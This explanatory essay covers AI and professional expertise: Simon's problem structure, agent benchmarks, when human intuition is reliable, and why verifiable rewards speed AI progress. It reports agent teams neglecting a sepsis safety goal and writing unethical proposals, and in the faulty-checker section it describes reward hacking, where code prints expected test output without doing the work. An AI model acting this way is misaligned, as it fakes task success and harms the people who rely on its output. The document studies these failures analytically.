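An ordinary tax return loses half a point because the client may leave out a relevant fact or describe one in a way that doesn't fit any box on the form. Contracts and diagnoses get the same total for different reasons. A lawyer can check that a contract includes what the client asked for, but only a dispute will show whether the wording holds up, and most contracts never reach one. A doctor chooses from a known range of questions, examinations and tests, and a laboratory result can confirm some diseases. But the most informative test may be too dangerous to perform, and patients can have two illnesses at once. Nobody can list all the options for a company strategy or predict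 how customers and rivals will respond.

There is no good reason to weight the conditions equally. A definite test may matter more for AI than the other five together, since developers can train models on results that a computer can check. The scores also vary within each profession. A multinational's tax return can depend on arguable valuations, while a standard lease may need little more than names and dates. Simon makes a similar exception for architects who use a stock design. Such differences within professions may be one reason a question's discipline explained so little of the variation in BusinessCaseBench scores, although Patel and colleagues did not measure structure.

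Results from the same benchmark cast some doubt on whether structure explains the differences between fields. Operations management, which involves many calculations about capacity and queues, seems better structured than business and government relations. Yet business and government relations had the highest partial-credit score of all the disciplines, and operations and service management had the lowest rate of complete answers. The marking might partly explain this, because several sensible remarks can each earn credit on an open question, but a wrong calculation usually earns none. If so, AI could look better on ill-structured work than it is.

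### The dispute over methods

Simon believed that ill-structured problems needed no fundamentally new methods. He sketched a system in which a problem solver works on one well-structured subproblem at a time, while a retrieval mechanism checks the problem and its surroundings for familiar features. When it recognises one, it retrieves relevant knowledge from memory, which may add a goal, a constraint or an option. AI programs of the time already did things like this on a small scale, and Simon thought the main thing they lacked was a very large memory.

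In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents have completed many real freelance projects to the standard a client would accept. The briefs contain some structure, but a freelancer still has to work out much of what the client wants. These results are hard to reconcile with the view, which some researchers still hold, that automated tools cannot be used on ill-structured problems. *Complex Cognition* (2026), a paper on software for visual data analysis, treats that view as obvious and says such problems usually need someone to structure them first.

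The planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber raised a different difficulty in 1973. They called problems of social policy, such as reducing crime or deciding where to build a motorway, "wicked". (The psychologist Robin Hogarth later used the word in a different sense, for settings in which feedback misleads people.) A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because people describe it differently depending on the solution they have in mind. The work also has no clear end. Solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and every attempt has lasting consequences, so planners can't experiment freely. Simon could accept all of this, having said much the same about irrevocable moves in chess. But wickedness is a serious obstacle to any method that depends on many attempts and a reliable score, however capable the solver is.

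Goel and the psychologist Peter Pirolli challenged Simon more directly in papers that accompany Pirolli's *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (1992). They accused him of refusing to recognise the difference between the rules of a game and the negotiable constraints on a design. They argued that the rules of a game or puzzle define it, so someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. Most design constraints, however, can be negotiated. An architect may persuade a client who wants a new house to renovate the old one, and this is still an architect's job. Designers use this freedom to change the problem until it suits a solution they already know how to produce. Goel and Pirolli also found that designers work in "leaky modules", putting one part on hold while they deal with another that affects it.

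In Goel's recordings, designers reached 1.3% of their statements by strict deduction, compared with 41% for people solving a number puzzle. The comparison is small, with three expert designers and two undergraduate puzzle solvers. Goel also concedes that the two kinds of problem are hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and operations. The differences appear only in a more abstract description. This matters because Simon's claim was about the basic mechanisms.

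Later evidence came from people with brain injuries. *Creative brains* (Goel, 2014) argues that designers need vague sketches early on, because a drawing with no fixed meaning can lead to new ideas, and that this requires a different mechanism from the step-by-step inference of later stages. It describes an architect with damage to the right frontal lobe who still had excellent intelligence and memory scores. Asked to redesign a laboratory, the patient produced unconnected fragments, whereas a healthy architect developed one idea through a series of drawings. In *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning*, Goel, Gossai and colleagues (2023) tested 56 veterans with penetrating brain injuries and 14 uninjured people. The 18 veterans with damage to one area at the front of the right hemisphere did worse than the uninjured group at planning a trip but not at a well-structured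 puzzle.

This suggests that people use an extra mechanism for ill-structured problems, though trip planning could simply be a more sensitive test of the same ability. Even if people do use one, a machine may not need it. Later developments in AI partly support each side. Goel suggested in 2014 that the extra mechanism might resemble "subsymbolic" models, which work by association instead of explicit rules. Language models are neural networks, a type of subsymbolic model, so the rule-based programs of 1973 were probably not enough. But the same language model can write a formal proof and analyse a business case, which supports Simon's view that well-structured and ill-structured problems don't need separate mechanisms.

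### AI agents that plan, retrieve and revise

Today's AI agents look a lot like Simon's sketch. A language model works on the immediate problem, its training and search tools give it a vast memory, and its tools' output shows the results of its actions. Web search greatly raised the leading models' scores on ORQA, the kind of gain Simon would have expected from a larger memory.

A large memory is useful only if the right item comes up at the right time. In the consultant experiment, GPT-4 missed the clue in the interview notes. Most of the failures that Sun and colleagues classified also began when the agent misunderstood the task or chose a bad approach, which suggests that agents have more trouble structuring a problem than solving it afterwards.

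Software benchmarks with changing requirements test whether agents can revise their work without breaking it. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) has 26 programming tasks in which an agent builds on its own code for 5 to 15 rounds. Automatic tests in each round cover the new requirements and the earlier ones that still apply. Most of the 13 agents scored 22–40 points higher when they did a single round starting from correct code than when they built on their own earlier code. By the fifth round, the overall pass rate was less than half its first-round level.

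Part of this decline comes from failures accumulating, because a failed round ends the attempt. An agent that passed each later round 84% of the time would also lose half of its first-round success rate by round five. But the errors were often the ones Simon described. The stronger agents reached later rounds, where they lost track of the specification and broke features that had worked before.

Agents are also poor at repairing such failures. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks, with feedback when they had not met a stated requirement. The best model completed 72.1% of the tasks, but across all models, agents recovered only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrections. Some repairs were incomplete or broke something else. The failed stages were presumably the harder ones, so the figure understates how well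 agents correct ordinary mistakes.

The order in which an agent receives its instructions also matters, much as it does for Simon's architect. *SpecPath* (2026) cites several studies in which presenting the same programming task differently changed how well AI did it.

### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when several agents divide a problem between them. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

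No program could meet both the safety and cost goals. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them and treating nobody else would cost an average of $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed, and a low safety score did not necessarily mean the code was faulty.

In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager agent split the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent, with every agent running on the same model. The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with the two weaker models.

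Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else to deal with. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it. Across the five models, the average advantage of a single agent over a team shrank from 24 points to 4 after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. They also identified the behaviours using another language model, which had been given the outcome of each run.

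A group chat, the nearest equivalent of the navy's round-table conference, helped somewhat with the two strongest models. Having agents review one another's modules did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. Teams organised this way were about as safe as a single agent.

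These measures resemble Simon's advice to settle general requirements early and organise the work around the connections between its parts. They also support his wider argument, because the researchers closed the gap by reorganising the work without changing the model.

The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. In a second programming task, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and maximize views, which again conflicted. Teams recommended more misinformation than single agents did, but diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. In another task, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with something unethical, such as evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent did, and an independent ethics lead corrected this. The gap was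 smaller for most of the newer models.

All five models were Anthropic's, and conflicting goals may make a team appear to overlook more than it would in ordinary work. The gap also didn't depend on general capability in any simple way. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task but the smallest, 3 points, on the news recommender. An organisation therefore can't assume that a team that is safe on one task will be safe on the next.

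## When human experts become reliable

Most of the benchmarks so far use professionals' work as the standard, comparing a model's document with a specialist's or its analysis with an instructor's solution. These comparisons are informative only if the professionals are good at the task, and in some fields people with decades of experience do little better than beginners.

The best-known account of when experience produces skill is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Klein had studied professionals, such as firefighters, whose quick judgements were impressively good, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong. They concluded that a professional's own confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right, and that intuition deserves trust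 when the field is predictable enough and the person has had a good chance to learn its patterns.

Reputation isn't a good guide to expertise either. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) defines expertise as knowledge of a particular domain, gained through experience or training, that leads to reproducibly better results. An astrologer may reason consistently and eloquently about the stars but doesn't meet this definition, because the predictions don't come true more often than anyone else's.

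### Recognising patterns

Research on expertise began with chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found that masters quickly thought of a few very good moves, while novices considered more but often missed the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later showed players a board for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters did much better than novices if the position came from a real game, but no better if the pieces were placed randomly. Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

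The firefighters Klein studied worked in a similar way. He and his colleagues expected commanders to choose between two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They recognised the kind of fire, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and they considered another only if they couldn't fix the first.

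Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation leads the expert to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. He had proposed much the same retrieval mechanism for ill-structured problems.

Experts may not know which cues they are using. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. The researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they had responded to. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a training programme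 for new staff. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) reports similar interviews about a dangerous bowel disease of newborns, which also revealed knowledge missing from nursing textbooks.

Interviews about remembered cases can't show how often a nurse suspected an infection that wasn't there. *How good is our diagnostic intuition?* (Hoops, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) counted the false alarms in an intensive care unit for children. When staff ordered a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, they also wrote down the result they expected. They foresaw 82% of the positive results, but only 28% of their positive predictions were right. Positive cultures were rare, so 41 correct warnings came with 107 false ones. Nurses and doctors did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Staff may have preferred to err on the side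 of alarm, since a missed infection can kill a child. Their intuition was useful for deciding whom to test but not accurate enough to replace the test.

### Valid environments and the chance to learn

Kahneman and Klein's requirement that a field be predictable means that observable cues must reliably predict outcomes. They call such a field a valid environment. A burning building usually gives signs that it is about to collapse, and a baby with an infection gives signs before the symptoms become obvious. But experience can't teach someone to predict share prices from public information, because if that information showed that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and the price would have risen.

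A valid environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but the cards and the betting contain enough information for them to bet better than unskilled players over time.

People also need plenty of practice, with feedback that is quick and clear. Weather forecasters get both, because they make a forecast every day and find out by the next day whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler cite a study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain. On many other kinds of question, people who say they are 90% sure are right only about 70% of the time.

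A field can have signs that reliably predict outcomes and still give people no opportunity to learn them. Kahneman and Klein's example is a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel frame. There may be signs that the building will fall, but no commander has seen enough such fires to recognize them.

#### Wicked environments

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson, in what Robin Hogarth called a "wicked" environment. He gives the example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, and the patients then fell ill, but he was giving them the disease because he did not wash his hands between patients.

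This doctor had a lot of practice and clear feedback that seemed to prove him right. With more experience, he would have become more confident and infected more people. To discover his mistake, he would have needed to see what happened to patients whose tongues he did not touch.

Less dramatic versions of this problem are common. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers see how the people they hire turn out but rarely learn how the rejected candidates would have done. A manager who hires only graduates of prestigious universities and finds that most do well has no evidence that the university made any difference. Emergency doctors see whether a patient improves in the first few hours but often don't learn what happens months later.

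#### Two complications

Kahneman and Klein expect a talented person with valid cues and good feedback to develop skill eventually, but their example of baseball scouts shows that this can take a long time. Scouts watched players for years and had access to statistics on the players' later careers, but they still put too much weight on things like a player's appearance. These mistakes persisted until analysts studied the statistics.

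People can also learn from feedback that they never received themselves. Larrick and Feiler give the example of poisonous mushrooms, which are dangerous to identify by individual trial and error. Medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone, so a doctor may know which treatment works best without having seen enough patients to work it out alone. This depends on the profession testing its beliefs, because untested beliefs can persist, as doctors' belief in bloodletting did for centuries.

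### Shanteau's two lists

Studies of experts reached conflicting conclusions partly because researchers studied different professions. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noted that decision researchers, who tended to find poor judgement, had looked mainly at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology. Cognitive scientists had looked mainly at fields such as physics and found impressive skill. Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed:

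| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

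He then looked for features of the work that distinguished the two groups:

| Good performance more likely | Poor performance more likely |
|---|---|
| The thing being judged stays the same | It changes |
| Decisions are about things | Decisions are about behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
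| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem divides into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

These features are tendencies, and there are exceptions. Test pilots are on the good list even though they judge an aircraft that is constantly moving. Some features may be results of expertise as much as causes, because once a profession understands its problems well, its members are likely to agree more and to develop better tools. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) gives a shorter explanation of why some professions have little skill: their outcomes are hard to measure, their feedback is poor, and they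 lack accurate tools.

Several of Shanteau's features resemble Simon's conditions for a well-structured problem, but more structure doesn't always increase experts' advantage over novices. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* argues that this advantage is greatest on moderately structured problems. This makes sense because a novice can often solve a fully structured problem by following the rules, and an expert may have nothing useful to base a judgment on when a problem has almost no structure.

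#### Skill in some tasks but not others

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because each profession includes tasks of both kinds. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is usual in professional work. An auditor may be very good at checking "hard" data, such as the money customers owe a company, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Physicians recognise the diseases they see often but sometimes meet one that is new to them. A nurse who suspects an infection soon gets a test result, but one who judges how a patient will cope at home may never hear what happened.

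Even weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Financial analysts can estimate what a company is worth from its earnings and the market's usual ratio of price to earnings, but consistently predicting whether its share price will rise is nearly impossible. Both tasks involve the same company and much the same information, so neither the analysts nor their clients can easily tell where the skill ends. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, therefore argue for assessing experts on specific tasks instead of whole professions.

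### Clinicians, formulas and political forecasts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from students' grades to whether patients would relapse or become violent. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

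A 2000 review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, found that formulas and other mechanical methods did better than clinicians in 63 studies and worse in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. Both formulas and clinicians could still be wrong much of the time.

The main reason appears to be that people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians judged from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate each clinician, using the weight that clinician seemed to give each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas always gave the same answer for the same scores, which the clinicians may not have done.

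The lens model, which psychologists use to analyse judgements, separates the causes of such errors. In a simplified form:

accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency

Accuracy here is the correlation between a person's judgements and the actual outcomes. Knowledge is how closely the person's weights on the cues match the best possible weights. Predictability is how well those best weights predict the outcome, and consistency is how faithfully the person applies their weights from case to case. The simplification leaves out anything the person notices that a weighted sum of the cues would miss.

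Suppose a clinician has a knowledge score of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.7, and the outcome has a predictability of 0.5. The clinician's accuracy is about 0.32. A formula that applies the clinician's weights with perfect consistency reaches 0.45, and the best possible formula reaches only 0.5. A student with a knowledge score of 0.8 and the same consistency as the clinician would reach 0.28, barely below the clinician.

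Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas have an advantage over professionals when outcomes are either very hard or very easy to predict. In low-validity environments, where cues are only weakly related to outcomes, formulas detect those cues and use them consistently. In highly predictable work, such as running an airport shuttle train, people perform well but occasionally stop paying attention. Professionals have the best chance against formulas between these extremes, especially when a case has unusual features or there are too few similar cases to build a formula from.

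Meehl's results don't apply directly to language models, because these can be inconsistent too, as their results on Humanity's Last Exam show. A model may therefore have broad knowledge but lack the consistency that made simple formulas so hard to beat.

#### Tetlock's forecasters

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) tested experts' forecasts of long-term political and economic events. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he collected 82,361 forecasts, and they were no more accurate than random guessing. Experts whom the media often consulted did worse than their less famous colleagues. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, while Larrick and Feiler describe political pundits as marginally better than novices.

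Kahneman and Klein attribute experts' failed forecasts to an unpredictable environment rather than to the experts themselves. They ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could have foreseen how.

The choice of questions also affected the result. According to a post from Econlib (2005), an economics website, Tetlock deliberately picked fairly difficult and controversial questions and left out ones that experts would have found stupid. His results therefore show that experts are overconfident about matters on which they disagree, but not that they are wrong about their field's core findings. This is another example of fractionated expertise. A specialist on Russia may know a lot about how its government works but be unable to say who will lead it in ten years.

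### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

The neonatal nurses had what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called *tacit knowledge*. He wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Most people, for example, can recognise a friend's face but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd.

Practice tends to make knowledge tacit. Larrick and Feiler compare this with driving, in which learners tell themselves each step and experienced drivers no longer think about the steps. Experts' accounts of their own methods are therefore often incomplete or even wrong, so researchers who tried to build expert knowledge into earlier AI systems could not simply ask experts for their rules.

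A written description can also lose something an expert would notice in the original. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from an accurate list of the features visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better if they read the list before seeing the photograph. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list, even when they saw the photograph afterwards. The list included both irrelevant and important features, and the experienced doctors were apparently better at finding the important ones themselves.

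AI systems that learn mainly from text may miss some of what experts know. For example, nurses may respond to a sign that no textbook mentions. Patients' records may not mention it either, because nurses are unlikely to write down a sign they aren't aware of using.

But tacit knowledge can leave traces in what people do. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) used records of 63,285 intensive-care patients from 208 American hospitals. The nurses' worry showed in how often they checked on a patient. They recorded the heart rate of patients who later died or had a cardiac arrest about 38 times on average, compared with 25 times for other patients, but wrote 1.3 notes per patient in both groups.

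The researchers then tried to predict 12 hours ahead which patients would deteriorate. They scored each method from 0 to 1 with a measure that rises with real cases caught and falls with false alarms. A standard score based on vital signs got 0.16, the frequency of nurses' observations got 0.19, and a model that used both got 0.25. Even the combined model caught only 28% of the patients who deteriorated, and about three-quarters of its warnings were false. Some of the extra observations may have come from hospital rules or doctors' orders rather than a nurse's intuition.

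Other researchers have used a system of this kind to analyse nurses' record-keeping and display warnings on a dashboard for the patient's care team. In a randomised trial with about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units that had the system, compared with 0.95% in units that did not, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The trial shows that software can use experts' behaviour without anyone first turning their knowledge into rules. It does not show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' tacit knowledge, because it tested the whole system, including the dashboard and staff training. The software still depends on the nurses, so it would lose its signal if a hospital replaced their rounds with automatic monitoring.

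### What it means to lag behind experts

A report that AI lags behind experts is worrying if the experts are mathematicians or accountants. It means much less if they are long-range political forecasters, who may be hardly better than novices. In the lens model, differences in knowledge have less effect on accuracy when outcomes are hard to predict. An AI system could therefore know considerably less than a political scientist and forecast almost as well. For the same reason, an AI system that matches the experts in such a field has not achieved much.

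If a benchmark's answer key comes from experts in a low-validity environment, it can reward a system for copying their mistakes and penalize it for correcting them. Business-school cases carry some of this risk, because an instructor's solution to a strategy question is an informed opinion about what would have worked. Where real outcomes are available, a better test is to score the AI against them, along with experts, novices and a simple formula.

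The same limits apply to people who check AI's work. Companies often promise that a qualified human will review what an AI system produces, but reviewers can catch only the mistakes they have the skill to recognize. An accountant can tell whether a tax return follows the rules, but a personnel manager reviewing an AI system's ranking of job candidates may have no reliable way to tell a good ranking from a bad one, and overruling the system could make the result worse. The manager can still make useful checks, such as whether the system read the applications correctly and followed the law.

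Fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, makes unreliable judgment harder to notice. An auditor who rightly approves the "hard" figures in an AI-written report may be much less able to judge its conclusion that there was no fraud, but approves both with one signature.

Reviewers can't rely on feeling sure. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt confident he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident in each new one. An organisation choosing reviewers should therefore look for evidence that they have been right about this kind of task before. Even skilled reviewers may miss AI's errors in practice if they are tired, rushed or too trusting.

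### Shanteau's lists and AI's strengths

If AI needed the same conditions as people, it would do best in the professions on Shanteau's good list. Some of those professions fit this prediction. Chess programs have been far better than any human player for years, and in mathematics Alpöge found his computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Physics fits at least in its mathematical parts, since the Navier–Stokes problem concerns the equations of fluid flow. In accounting, Claude Opus 5 did far better than the licensed accountants in Barton's study.

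The list of professions in which experts perform poorly fits the pattern less neatly. Statistical formulas were already outperforming clinical psychologists in the 1950s, and lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgement with algorithms. A machine can more easily outperform professionals who lack skill, even though its own predictions are often wrong. The list is therefore a better guide to where both people and AI will struggle to be accurate than to which of them will do better.

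Livestock judging and test piloting are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI and people need the same conditions. Direct comparisons with current AI are scarce, so this judgement is based on what the jobs involve. A livestock judge looks at a live animal from several angles and watches how it moves, and visual perception is still a common source of AI errors. Soil judges and grain inspectors also handle the material they assess. Autopilots can fly an aircraft, but a test pilot's job is to find out how a new aircraft behaves in conditions nobody has tried.

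People can become skilled in all of these jobs, and a test pilot gets feedback within seconds, so good feedback alone can't explain why AI is strong in chess and mathematics but not in flying untested aircraft. One difference is that a chess position or a proof consists entirely of symbols, so a computer can make and score millions of attempts at almost no cost. An AI can't learn to test aircraft by crashing millions of real prototypes. Practice in a simulator is cheap, but a simulator can reproduce only the behaviour that engineers already know how to model, and a test pilot's job is to discover the behaviour they don't.

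## Why AI improves fastest where results can be checked

Developers now train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, much as they train chess programs. This training is the most popular explanation for why AI has improved faster in mathematics and programming than in most other professions. If this explanation is right, AI will also improve quickly in any field where someone finds a cheap and accurate way to score its work.

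### How a model learns from checks

A language model starts by learning to predict text, which is a kind of imitation. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. The developers give the model a problem, such as an equation to solve or a program to write.
2. The model makes many attempts, writing out its reasoning each time.
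3. A checker scores every attempt. It might compare an answer with an answer key, or run a program through a set of tests.
4. The training adjusts the model so that the reasoning in successful attempts becomes more likely and the reasoning in failed attempts becomes less likely.
5. The developers repeat this with new problems.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four of them pass. In a common version of the method, the training compares each attempt's score with the average, here 0.25. It makes passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely, and it adjusts more for each pass because a pass is 0.75 above the average while a failure is only 0.25 below it. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the most useful problems are those the model can solve only some of the time.

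This takes a very large number of attempts, so automatic checking matters a lot. If an expert needed 20 minutes to mark each attempt, marking a million would take about 170 years of full-time work. A program that took one second per attempt would finish in about 12 days, or about 17 minutes if a thousand copies ran at once. Toner points out that complicated tasks also need specialised graders, so companies can't solve the problem by hiring cheap labour.

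### Faulty checkers

A fast checker is useful only if it is accurate. Suppose it passes every right attempt but also some of the wrong ones. If 20% of attempts are right, then

share of rewarded attempts that are right = 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × share of wrong attempts that pass)

The same calculation for a harder problem, on which only 2% of attempts are right, gives much lower figures:

| Wrong attempts that pass | Rewarded attempts that are right (20% of attempts right) | Rewarded attempts that are right (2% of attempts right) |
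|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 67% |
| 30% | 45% | 6% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can therefore distort training on hard ones. Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If the checker in the top row also rejected half of the right attempts, 93% of the rewarded attempts on the easier problem would still be right, though the model would have fewer rewarded attempts to learn from.

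It also matters whether the checker's mistakes are random. In a simplified version of training, the model's attempts after each round have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the attempts that were just rewarded. If the checker passes a random 30% of wrong answers, the share of right answers rises from 20% to 45% after one round, 74% after two and 90% after three, because wrong answers are filtered again each round. But some checkers always pass the same kind of wrong answer, such as a program that prints the expected test results without doing the calculation. If 30% of the wrong answers are of this kind, the share of right answers rises to 45% and stays there, even though every answer now passes. Real training can do worse if cheating is easier to learn than solving the problem.

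Tests can also be accurate but incomplete. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* cites a study of SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The study found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, so they also care whether a change is readable and fits the rest of the project.

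### Verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized the link between checking and progress in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. A few are harder to check than to do. It is easy to propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

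According to verifier's law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions for a task to be verifiable in this sense:

1. **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. **Speed.** Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scale.** Many solutions can go through the check at once.
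4. **Low noise.** The score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. **Continuous reward.** The check can rank solutions to the same problem instead of only passing or failing them.

The objective truth condition is close to Simon's definite test of success, and the other four conditions affect how much a model can learn from practice. Continuous reward helps when every attempt fails, because a program that passes seven of ten tests can still receive a higher reward than one that passes two.

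Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives a shorter list of requirements, which apply to the environment where the AI practises. The environment has to be resettable, so that the AI can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Contract negotiations fail the first requirement, because a lawyer can't start again with a counterparty who remembers the last offer. Karpathy compares this with the 1980s, when the best clue to whether computers would take over a task was whether somebody could specify its steps, as with typing and bookkeeping. With AI, developers can automate tasks whose results they can verify.

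A verifiable goal may still be the wrong one. Karpathy's examples of verifiable goals include the time people spend watching videos, which a company can measure precisely and train a system to increase, whether or not viewers are better off.

Having a definite answer is also different from being easy to check. Toner's example is a chemist who asks whether a particular series of reactions will produce a substance. The question has a right answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that must fit a given set of constraints has no single correct version, but checking whether it fits them is fairly easy.

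"Law" is too strong a name for Wei's claim that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because Wei offers no measure of either and so nobody can test it. The main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which were easy to verify. But Wei also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark is unlikely to become popular, which leaves few of them for comparison.

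Easy checking makes fast progress possible but doesn't guarantee it, and AI still does some checkable tasks badly. Counting the objects in a picture seems to meet all five conditions, since developers can generate endless pictures with known counts and give more credit to closer guesses. Yet *HumanSightBench* found that counting is still a weak point even for the best models. Guesses at a long random password are also easy to check, but practice doesn't help because a near miss gets the same rejection as any other wrong guess.

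### People and places that nobody can simulate

The journalist Timothy Lee argues in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026) that most professions can't provide the kind of practice that made AI so good at programming. He draws on the robotics concept of the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a simulation and the real setting where a system has to work.

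The robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk by trial and error in a simulation, which gave it years' worth of practice in a few hours. The real robot could then walk without further changes. Trial and error worked less well when researchers used it to teach a simulated hand to hammer a nail, and the hand learned an awkward grip. Unlike a floor, a hammer moves as the robot uses it, so if the simulated forces are slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that fails with a real hammer.

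Lee compares Go, programming and mathematics to walking. Go has the same rules in training as in a match, and a Python program follows the same rules wherever it runs. Lee considers most white-collar work closer to hammering, because it involves clients, colleagues and other people whose reactions are almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore doubts the common expectation that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

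A developer could try to get round this by having one AI model play the client while another practises giving advice. The adviser would then learn to satisfy the simulated client, who may be easier to please than a real one. To correct this, the developer would need a lot of information about how real clients behave. *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, an earlier article in Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, similarly argues that accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data. Opponents who change their behaviour in response to the AI would be even harder to simulate.

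Lee's argument works better for whole professions than for the tasks within them. A lawyer has to persuade judges, but also has to find every clause about repairs in a 300-page lease. An AI developer can create practice tasks for finding clauses without simulating a person.

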